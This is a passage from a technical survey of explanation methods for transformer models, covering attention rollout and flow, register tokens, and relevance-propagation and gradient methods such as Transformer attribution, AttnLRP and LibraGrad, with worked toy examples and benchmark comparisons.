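| a | 0.2 | +1.0 | 0 |
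| b | 0.8 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

For "cat", the attention map ranks the patches in the wrong order and doesn't show that b is evidence against the class. The map is the same for "dog", because the weights don't depend on the class being explained. The table is also too simple, since it treats the contributions as if they went straight into the scores. In a real transformer, they first pass through nonlinear feed-forward networks, where a contribution can shrink, grow or change sign.

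### The dispute over language models

The best-known argument about attention as explanation mainly concerned BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and the classifier uses that average. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

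One of their examples is a negative film review in which the word "waste" received a high weight. They kept the hidden states fixed and replaced the attention weights with a set that put more weight on "was". The model's output stayed at 0.01, a clearly negative prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

For each text, they then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. The clearest exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes. When the network classified a patient as diabetic, changing the weights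 did change the output, probably because a few words in such notes are decisive.

Agreement with other measures was also weak. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. For a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This contrast suggests that the problem arises because a BiLSTM mixes information across words. Its hidden state for "was" can contain information from the whole review, including "waste". The attention weight applies to that mixture, but the heatmap shows it over a single word.

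In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but disputed their alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text, so they had not shown that a trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer *an* explanation without being the only one. The network combines the 179 tokens of an average review in the IMDb film dataset into one number, and many combinations will give the same number.

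In their first experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter made all the attention weights equal. On two tasks of sorting news texts by topic, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell by less than 0.01, so replacing the weights there could prove little. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the network from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between runs, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for the same patients less striking.

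Next they trained complete rival networks. For each text, a rival $a$ had to match the predictions $\hat{y}_b$ of the original network $b$ while moving its attention $\alpha_a$ away from the original's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD and KL measure the distance between two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. On IMDb, one rival model had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and their attention weights diverged by 0.405 on average. So even a coherent, fully trained model can reach the same answers with quite different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction, though they found that such weights are harder to find than Jain and Wallace had suggested.

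Their last test asked whether the weights are any use outside the network that produced them. They trained a small network that sees each word without its neighbours and has to weight the words as instructed. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
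| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently pick out informative words, and in three of the four tasks the rival's weights don't. But a word can be informative about the answer even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it, so this is better evidence that attention is useful than that it is faithful. Jain and Wallace's experiment shows that we can't infer from a heatmap that the output depended on the weights being where they were, but it doesn't show that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

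It is unclear how far either result extends to other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train rival models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different attention on those tasks.

### Following attention back to the input

A BiLSTM mixes information between words before its one attention layer, while a transformer mixes it between tokens again in every layer. In the toy example, b takes in content from a in layer 1, so part of what [CLS] draws from b in layer 2 originally came from a. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to trace such content back to the input in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*.

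The simpler one is attention rollout. It first averages the attention maps of all heads in a layer. To account for the skip connection, it adds the identity matrix $I$ to the attention map $A$. Dividing by two makes the rows add up to one again. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

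The heatmap is the row of $R$ that belongs to [CLS]. In the toy example, with the tokens in the order [CLS], a, b, the calculation for this row is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.50 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each rollout entry is the sum of the strengths of all paths between two tokens, where a path's strength is the product of its weights. Content from a can reach the final [CLS] through [CLS] itself (0.5 × 0.4), through a (0.1 × 1) or through b (0.4 × 0.5), for a total of 0.50. The total for b is 0.25, and the remaining 0.25 is from [CLS] itself. Rollout therefore gives a twice the weight of b, although the last layer alone gives b four times the weight of a.

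The equal split between attention and skip connection is an assumption. In a real network, the balance depends on the relative sizes of the two vectors and can differ between tokens. If layer 1 had replaced b's content with a's, the correct row for b would be (0, 1, 0), and the result would be 0.70 for a and 0.05 for b.

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe also share its capacity. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the most that could pass between the final [CLS] and each input token. For a, the three paths carry 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, for a total of 0.9. For b, the total is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The values needn't add up to one, because the algorithm computes each maximum separately.

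Attention flow takes far more computation than rollout. With $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, the number of steps grows as $d \cdot n^2$ for rollout and as $d^2 \cdot n^4$ for flow. For ViT-Base, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, that is roughly 470,000 steps for rollout and 217 billion for flow, ignoring constant factors.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the answer depends on "key". To estimate each word's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. These are the average rank correlations with the final layer's scores for [CLS]:

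| | Word replacement, verb task | Gradients, verb task | Gradients, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The first two columns cover 2,000 sentences and show a clear gain over raw attention. The third covers only 100 sentences and comes from DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, where all three methods are nearly useless for predicting the gradient. In the verb task, raw attention's correlation with word replacement was highest in the first layer, at 0.69, and fell to about zero in the middle layers, by which point the tokens had mixed.

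Neither rollout nor attention flow shows whether a token counts for or against a prediction. In a sentence that began with "the article on" and continued with "large systems", the network correctly chose a singular verb. Both methods gave high scores to "article", which supports the singular, and to "systems", which if anything supports the plural. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of the methods' simplifications. They add that in models where each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in most text generators, both methods will favour the start of the text unless one corrects for this.

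### Hot spots in the background

Attention maps of large vision transformers often have bright spots on empty sky or a plain wall. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced these spots to a small group of tokens with unusually long vectors. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, most patch tokens had a final vector with a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They tended to belong to patches that looked much like their neighbours, so the network could discard their content without losing much information.

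To find out what high-norm tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. In identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph, they reached 17.1% accuracy from an ordinary token, 79.1% from a high-norm token and 87.3% from [CLS]. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

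A heatmap that highlights a patch of sky may therefore correctly show where [CLS] got its information and still mislead the viewer, because that information is about the aeroplane. Similarly, patch b in the toy example takes in content from a before [CLS] draws on b. Rollout passes some of the credit back to a, but its fixed split leaves half of b's content with b in every layer, even if the network has discarded that content.

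High attention may also have little effect. In OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, Darcet and colleagues saw the unusual tokens clearly in the queries and keys but not in the values. The learned matrix that produces the values seemed to filter them out. The researchers left the study of this observation for later work.

Their remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch and are discarded at the end. Models trained with registers no longer produced high-norm patch tokens, and one register was enough to remove the visible spots. But this means training a new model, which raises the same problem as rebuilding VGGnet for CAM. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens, but this still alters the computation one wanted to explain. The paper also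 relates these tokens to "attention sinks" in language models, which are tokens that receive excessive attention.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2. In other models, the bright spots in attention maps didn't always coincide with the high-norm tokens. The second-largest DINOv2, for example, had bright spots where the norms looked normal, so checking the norms does not reliably detect misleading spots. Small models can also have high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the cause an open question.

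### What happens to rollout in deep networks

Rollout multiplies one matrix per layer, and each multiplication averages rows of the product so far. With enough layers the rows can become nearly identical. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows $r_i$ and $r_k$ of the rollout matrix:

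$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |r_{ij} - r_{kj}|$$

A value of 1 means that two rows have nothing in common, and 0 means that all rows are the same. In the toy example, the value is 0.6 after layer 1. If both patches again attend only to a in layer 2, it falls to 0.5.

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of different depths to estimate people's age from 72 measurements, mostly from blood samples, with one token per measurement. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed. In the deeper networks, every token therefore had practically the same rollout profile. If the same thing happens in a vision transformer, the row for [CLS] will be almost the same as the row for any patch. It will show which patches spread their content most widely according to the attention maps, but give little information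 about what [CLS] in particular used. The rate of decline may differ, though, since Biccari and colleagues' networks had no [CLS] token and processed no images.

Multiplication alone does not explain the common profile. The profile's distance from uniform was about 0.15 in trained networks, compared with 0.018 in networks with random weights. On average, three to five of its six highest-ranked measurements were also in the top six from a gradient-based method, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. Over all 72 measurements, however, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout to describe how attention spreads through a network, and state explicitly that they do not use it as a faithful explanation of the network's predictions.

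### Weighting the heads by gradient

Rollout gives every head equal weight and produces the same heatmap for every class. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) addresses both problems by computing the gradient of a class score with respect to the attention maps. It adds up the absolute gradients for each head (or takes the square root of the summed squares), scales the totals to sum to one, and uses them to weight the heads before applying rollout.

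They tested this on a large vision transformer with Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For two of their measures, they show the network only the part of the image that the heatmap selects. Average drop is the mean percentage by which the class score falls, and average increase is the share of images for which it rises.

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) |
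|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |
| Rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR (squared gradients) | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |

GMAR beat plain rollout on all four measures, though only slightly on insertion, and Grad-CAM still beat GMAR on two of them, average increase and deletion. The gain over rollout is plausible, since some heads matter more to a prediction than others. But GMAR uses absolute gradients, so a head that lowers the class score can count as much as one that raises it. The class also affects only how much weight each head gets, so each head's attention map is the same for every class. Chefer and colleagues instead weight every entry of each map by its gradient, and report better scores than rollout's.

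## Relevance propagation through transformers: Chefer et al. and successors

Rollout follows only the attention weights, so it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) covers every layer. It starts from a class score, divides it among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons of the layer before, and continues back to the input. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to measure how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. The original LRP rules work poorly for several operations in transformers.

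### Dividing relevance in one layer

Suppose a neuron adds up two inputs with the values 2 and 1, and their weights are 3 and 2. The inputs contribute 6 and 2, and the neuron's output is 8. If the neuron has a relevance of 4, LRP divides the 4 in the same proportion, so the inputs get 3 and 1. A neighbouring neuron receives the same inputs with weights of 1 and 2, so each input contributes 2. If this neuron has a relevance of 2, each input gets 1 from it. The inputs now have 4 and 2, and their total of 6 is what the two neurons had between them. In general,

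$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

LRP is meant to keep this total the same in every layer, a property known as conservation. In practice, software adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives the ε-rule. A neuron's constant term also takes a share, so some relevance is not passed back to the preceding layer. Relevance passes unchanged through functions with one input and one output, such as ReLU.

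In a purely linear network, an input's relevance equals its value times its overall weight, and so does gradient times input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this product also equals the drop in output when the input is set to zero. In a transformer, relevance, gradient times input and the drop in output differ.

### What goes wrong in a transformer

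The LRP rule divides by a sum of contributions, which can be much smaller than the contributions themselves. If two inputs contribute 6 and −5, the neuron's output is 1, and the rule turns a relevance of 1 into 6 and −5. In ReLU networks, where activations are never negative, LRP can avoid this by counting only positive weights. Transformers mostly use GELU, a smoother function that can output negative values. Chefer and colleagues therefore keep only the input-weight pairs whose product is positive, including pairs where both are negative. With contributions of 6, 2 and −5, the first two inputs get three quarters and one quarter of the relevance, and the third gets nothing. This keeps the relevance values small but discards the evidence against the class at each of these layers.

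Skip connections cause the same problem, though they have no weights to select. Suppose one adds 100 and −99 to get 1. If the sum has relevance 1, the two inputs receive relevances of 100 and −99. These still add up to 1, but the values passed back to earlier layers are about a hundred times larger in magnitude. Each transformer layer has two skip connections, so this growth can repeat many times.

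Matrix products break conservation of relevance. In 2 × 3 = 6, the whole result depends on each factor, so the LRP formula assigns the full relevance of 6 to each, for a total of 12. Chefer and colleagues prove that this doubling occurs for matrix products in general. Every attention head contains two matrix products, one between queries and keys and one between attention weights and values.

Their remedy for skip connections and products is to rescale the relevance afterwards. Let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the total relevance of the two sides of the operation, and $S$ the total that arrived from the layer above:

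$$\bar{R}^u = R^u \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{S}{S_u}$$

The formula for $v$ is the same with $u$ and $v$ swapped. In the product, 6 and 6 become 3 and 3. In the skip connection, 100 and −99 become about 0.503 and 0.497. These add up to 1 and can't explode, but the side that lowered the sum by 99 now has positive relevance, almost as much as the other side. The rescaling restores the total but doesn't ensure that each share still reflects what its side contributed.

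### From relevance to a heatmap

Chefer and colleagues don't use the relevance that arrives at the pixels. They stop at each attention map $A$, where they have one relevance value and one gradient for every pair of tokens. The gradient is the rate at which the chosen class score would rise if one token gave another more attention. They multiply the two, set negative results to zero and average over the heads. As in rollout, they then add the identity matrix and multiply the matrices of all blocks (a block is one transformer layer):

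$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

The heatmap is the [CLS] row of $C$. The paper numbers the blocks from the output, so block 1 is the last one the network computes. The procedure starts with a relevance of 1 for the class in question and 0 for all others, so it can explain any class, whether or not the network predicted it. Chefer and colleagues later called the method Transformer attribution.

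Setting negative values to zero before averaging prevents heads from cancelling each other out. If one head gives a pair of tokens +0.4 and another gives it −0.4, the average is 0.2 instead of 0. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for adding up contributions that should have cancelled, but their own method partly has the same fault. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds that the product of gradient and relevance approximates the mean of squared relevance, which is no longer a share of the class score.

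### How large is the margin?

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base with the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and compared its heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines for 4,276 others. One baseline, partial LRP, comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used relevance to rank the heads of a translation model and stopped there without returning to the input. Chefer and colleagues used the relevance of the last attention map as its heatmap. The scores below are for the predicted class:

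| Method | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher) | Difference between the two | Mean intersection over union (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 | 61.95 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 | 40.82 |
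| LRP back to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 | 32.89 |

A heatmap of random numbers would score about the same whether one removed its highest-valued or lowest-valued pixels first. The two scores are also close for LRP propagated all the way to the pixels, so the unmodified rules gave almost no information about which pixels mattered for ViT-Base's predictions.

Chefer and colleagues claim a large margin in both perturbation tests. The claim is fair for positive perturbation, where Transformer attribution's score is 15% lower than rollout's and 13% lower than partial LRP's. In negative perturbation, its lead over rollout is about one point, which is probably real given the number of photographs but isn't large. In intersection over union, it leads rollout by 6.5 points and partial LRP by 4. Its lead over rollout is smaller on mean average precision, another comparison with the outlines,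 where it scores 86.03 and rollout scores 84.76.

The stronger result is that the method's heatmaps depend on the class being explained. When Chefer and colleagues computed heatmaps for the true class instead of the predicted one, the positive perturbation score improved to 16.04 and the negative score to 55.04, while partial LRP's scores did not change. In photographs containing two different objects, only Grad-CAM and Transformer attribution produced clearly different heatmaps for the two classes.

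In the ablations, replacing the gradients with attention weights gave scores of 18.23 on the positive perturbation test and 52.88 on the negative one. Applying the full formula to only the last block gave 18.01 and 52.43. Both variants still beat rollout on the positive test but fall slightly behind it on the negative one. A block near the input did much worse by itself, at 27.33 and 37.42. The last block therefore accounts for most of the result, and multiplying across blocks improves the scores by one or two points.

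Chefer and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. People had marked the passages that justified each verdict, and the test measured how well the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens matched those passages. Transformer attribution matched them best at every number of tokens. They note that partial LRP had an advantage because the annotators marked whole sentences and partial LRP highlights positive and negative words alike. Rollout put most of its weight on a separator token that carries no text. In one review, BERT's tokeniser had split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two halves supported opposite verdicts. An annotator would mark the whole word, so a heatmap that correctly separates the halves scores no better on this test.

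### Leaving out the relevance

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replace relevance with the attention weights themselves. Later comparisons call this method GenAtt. It updates a matrix $R$ in the order in which the network runs, starting from the identity matrix:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big((\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

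The three-token example from the discussion of rollout shows how this makes the result class-specific. In layer 1, [CLS] attends 0.8 to patch a and 0.2 to patch b, and both patches attend only to a. If all gradients in this layer are +1, the update gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, [CLS] attends 0.2 to a and 0.8 to b. For "cat", let the gradient be +1 for a and −1 for b. The method drops b's weight because the product is negative, and adds 0.2 times a's row to the [CLS] row:

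$$(1,\ 0.8,\ 0.2) + 0.2 \cdot (0,\ 2,\ 0) = (1,\ 1.2,\ 0.2)$$

Patch a scores 1.2 and b scores 0.2. For "dog", the signs are reversed, so the method adds 0.8 times b's row:

$$(1,\ 0.8,\ 0.2) + 0.8 \cdot (0,\ 1,\ 1) = (1,\ 1.6,\ 1.0)$$

Now a scores 1.6 and b scores 1.0. Patch a still leads because b took in content from a in layer 1, but b's score is up from 0.2 for "cat". That 0.2 comes from layer 1, where the example assumes all gradients are positive. In a real network, those gradients would also depend on the class. On the same scale, rollout scores patch a at 2 and patch b at 1 for both classes.

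The order of multiplication also matters. A reader who took block 1 in the 2020 formula to be the layer nearest the input would multiply the matrices in the wrong order. For "dog", this gives 0.8 for patch a and 1.0 for patch b, which reverses their ranking. The calculation uses zero gradients for the last layer's patch rows because the classifier ignores their output.

On ViT-Base, GenAtt, which omits LRP relevance, scored slightly worse than Transformer attribution in positive perturbation (17.32 against 17.03) and slightly better in negative perturbation (54.61 against 54.16). Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP is unnecessary here, and their results support this. Omitting LRP also saves work, since it needs custom code for every kind of layer, whereas GenAtt only records the attention maps and their gradients.

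### Images with text, and object detectors

GenAtt is mainly meant for models with more than one kind of input. LXMERT, for instance, answers questions about photographs. It has self-attention within the text and within the image, and co-attention, in which words attend to image regions and regions attend to words. GenAtt keeps a separate matrix for each combination. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ describe how words depend on other words and regions on other regions, and start as identity matrices. $R^{ti}$ describes how much each word depends on each region, and starts at zero because no co-attention layer has mixed the two inputs yet. $R^{it}$ describes how much each region depends on each word, and also starts at zero.

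When text tokens exchange information, they also pass on what they have learned from the image:

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}^{tt} R^{ti}$$

If the word "cat" has a score of 0.5 for some region, and [CLS] draws on "cat" with a weight of 0.4, the region's score for [CLS] rises by 0.2. When text attends to the image directly, the update also includes the earlier mixing on both sides:

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top} \bar{A}^{ti} \bar{R}^{ii}$$

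The bars on the two self-attention matrices indicate that part of each matrix has been rescaled. Each matrix starts as the identity, and multiplying by gradients tends to make the part added later small relative to it, so the method scales each row of the added part to sum to one. A further update, $R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}^{ti} R^{it}$, accounts for text information that passed into the image regions and back. The final heatmap takes its scores for the regions from the [CLS] row of $R^{ti}$ and its scores for the words from the [CLS] row of $R^{tt}$.

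Chefer and colleagues removed image regions or words from 10,000 questions and recorded LXMERT's accuracy:

| Method | Image, positive (lower is better) | Image, negative (higher) | Text, positive (lower) | Text, negative (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAtt | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |
| GenAtt with relevance put back | 51.10 | 62.41 | 21.68 | 48.25 |
| Transformer attribution | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
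| Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |

The differences for images are small, partly because LXMERT can often answer correctly from the question alone. For text, rollout did worse than chance, since removing its top-ranked words first hurt the model's performance less than removing its bottom-ranked words first. Transformer attribution has no rule for co-attention, so Chefer and colleagues adapted it by using the last co-attention map, and its image scores reflect that adaptation.

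DETR, an object detector, has an encoder that processes the image and a decoder with one token for each possible object. GenAtt gives each detected object its own heatmap. Chefer and colleagues turned these heatmaps into outlines for 5,000 COCO photographs and measured average precision. GenAtt reached 13.1, Transformer attribution 7.2, raw attention 5.6 and rollout 0.1. This is a large relative gain, but they had to lower the required intersection over union from the usual 0.5 to 0.2, and they left out small objects. At a stricter threshold, they say, GenAtt was only two or three times better than chance and the other methods were barely better. GenAtt's precision fell to 11.7 without the row scaling, and to 0.1 when each update replaced the old matrix instead of adding to it.

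### AttnLRP: better rules for attention

Achtibat and colleagues went back to LRP and tried to carry relevance through the whole transformer. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so a relevance of 6 for 2 × 3 becomes 3 and 3. For an attention output $O = AV$, the weight with which token $j$ attends to token $i$ receives

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}}$$

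and the value vectors receive the same total. This conserves the sum without any rescaling afterwards, and Achtibat and colleagues show that the equal division agrees with the Shapley value when the baseline is zero.

The softmax needed more care. When all its inputs are zero, it still outputs equal weights, as if it contained a constant term. Earlier versions of LRP forced all the relevance back onto the inputs, including inputs close to zero. The next step then divides by those inputs, and the numbers explode. AttnLRP lets the hidden constant absorb part of the relevance. For an input $x_i$ with softmax output $s_i$, the rule is

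$$R_{x_i} = x_i \Big( R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j} \Big)$$

An input of zero gets zero relevance. To compare the rules, Achtibat and colleagues asked a language model how high a 1922 expedition had climbed on Mount Everest. AttnLRP's relevances lay between −4 and 4. Two older softmax rules, one of them used in Transformer attribution, produced values up to $10^{15}$, and their heatmaps looked like noise. Achtibat and colleagues therefore left Transformer attribution out of their main comparison and included GenAtt.

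Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which Achtibat and colleagues treat as a constant. Ali and colleagues had proposed this in 2022 in CP-LRP, which also treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the value vectors. CP-LRP is a useful comparison because it lacks AttnLRP's rules for the softmax and for products. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues also use the γ-rule, an older variant of LRP that reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions.

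They removed tokens from most to least important and the other way round, and measured the area between the two curves. Higher is better, and random heatmaps score close to zero:

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| GenAtt | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | not tested | not tested |
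| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On the vision transformer, nearly all of AttnLRP's lead comes from the γ-rule, which raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. The new rules for attention added only 0.13. Users must choose the strength of the γ-rule, and Achtibat and colleagues say that adjusting it remains crucial for vision transformers. They didn't use the γ-rule on the language models, so more of the gain there comes from the new attention rules. The gain was clearest on Mixtral 8x7B, which contains extra softmax steps that route each token to different sub-networks. When this model answered questions about a text, AttnLRP's top-scoring token was in the marked answer in 96% of cases, compared with 91% for GenAtt and 50% for CP-LRP.

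AtMan did badly in the removal tests but well at identifying the answers that humans had labeled. On Mixtral, its intersection over union was 0.83, compared with 0.72 for AttnLRP and 0.40 for GenAtt. So a method can match human labels closely while poorly ranking tokens by their effect on the model.

Because AttnLRP assigns relevance to every neuron during the backward pass, researchers can also use it to choose which neurons to change in an experiment. Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 continued with "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a relevant neuron that responds to texts about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the continuation changed to a candy store. This is only one example, but the intervention tests whether the neurons affect the output, which inspecting a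 heatmap can't do.

### LibraGrad: repairing the gradient

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) starts from gradients instead of relevance. In a ReLU network, the output exactly equals the input times its gradient, plus the sum of each constant term inside the network times its gradient. Mehri and colleagues call this property FullGrad-completeness and show that transformers lack it.

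Gradient times input need not sum to the output when values are multiplied or divided. For 2 × 3 = 6, the gradients are 3 and 2, so gradient times input gives 6 and 6, which sum to twice the output, as in LRP. For 6 ÷ 2 = 3, the gradients are 0.5 and −1.5, so it gives 3 and −3, which sum to zero. Layer normalisation contains a division of this kind. Doubling every value in a vector hardly changes the normalised result, so gradient times input, summed over the vector, is almost zero even though the output depends on the vector.

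LibraGrad changes only the backward pass. It treats the attention weights, the standard deviation in layer normalisation and the gating part of GELU as constants. Where two branches of a feed-forward network multiply each other, it halves the gradient of each. This brings it close to LRP. CP-LRP treats attention and normalisation the same way, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which studies forecasting models, likewise writes a version of AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient.

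One can combine the repaired gradient with any gradient-based method. Mehri and colleagues favour FullGrad+, which adds up gradient times input for every layer and includes the constant terms. They masked the most important parts first and scored the loss of accuracy, so higher is better:

| Method | ViT-B | ViT-B with LibraGrad | Mean of seven other models | The same with LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
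| Random | 26.5 | | 25.4 | |
| Rollout | 35.4 | | 31.3 | |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 | | 44.9 | |
| Gradient times input | 34.4 | 38.6 | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| GenAtt | 58.2 | 61.6 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 | 40.6 | 64.2 |

The means for rollout and GenAtt cover six models, because the seventh has no [CLS] token. On ViT-B, the repair and adding up the layers each score below 45 alone, but together they reach 63.1. On EVA2-S, leaving out the repair to layer normalisation lowered the score most, from 71.7 to 49.9. The score was 65.2 without the repair to attention and 71.6 without the repair to GELU. LibraGrad also helped with MLP-Mixer, which has no attention.

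The averages reported by Mehri and colleagues strongly favour LibraGrad, but their tables also contain exceptions to their claim that it improves gradient-based methods universally. For gradient times input on a set of X-ray images, the score fell from 25.5 to 21.6. For a variant of Grad-CAM on DeiT3, a large vision transformer, agreement with object outlines fell from 60.3 to 46.7.

They also measured how far each heatmap's total was from the network's output. The error was zero for LibraGrad and FullGrad, as the proof requires, and 13.6 on average for AttnLRP. Integrated gradients, which should be complete in theory, were off by 6.2 with 50 steps. But a complete heatmap isn't necessarily faithful, because putting the entire score on a single pixel would also give the right total.

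### Comparisons that disagree

Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP scored far higher than GenAtt on ViT-B with ImageNet photographs (6.19 against 2.60), whereas Mehri and colleagues found GenAtt far ahead (58.2 against 38.5). One study measured the area between two removal curves and the other measured only the removal of the most important parts, but that difference alone would not usually reverse such a large gap. The γ-rule is a likely cause. Without it, CP-LRP did about as well as GenAtt in Achtibat and colleagues' test, so AttnLRP with an unsuitable setting could easily fall behind.

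The architecture also affects which method scores higher. In Mehri and colleagues' tests, AttnLRP beat GenAtt 63.5 to 40.7 on EVA2-S but lost 21.8 to 53.0 on FlexiViT-L. A ranking from one vision transformer is therefore weak evidence for the ranking on another, even when the researchers, the measure and the photographs are the same.

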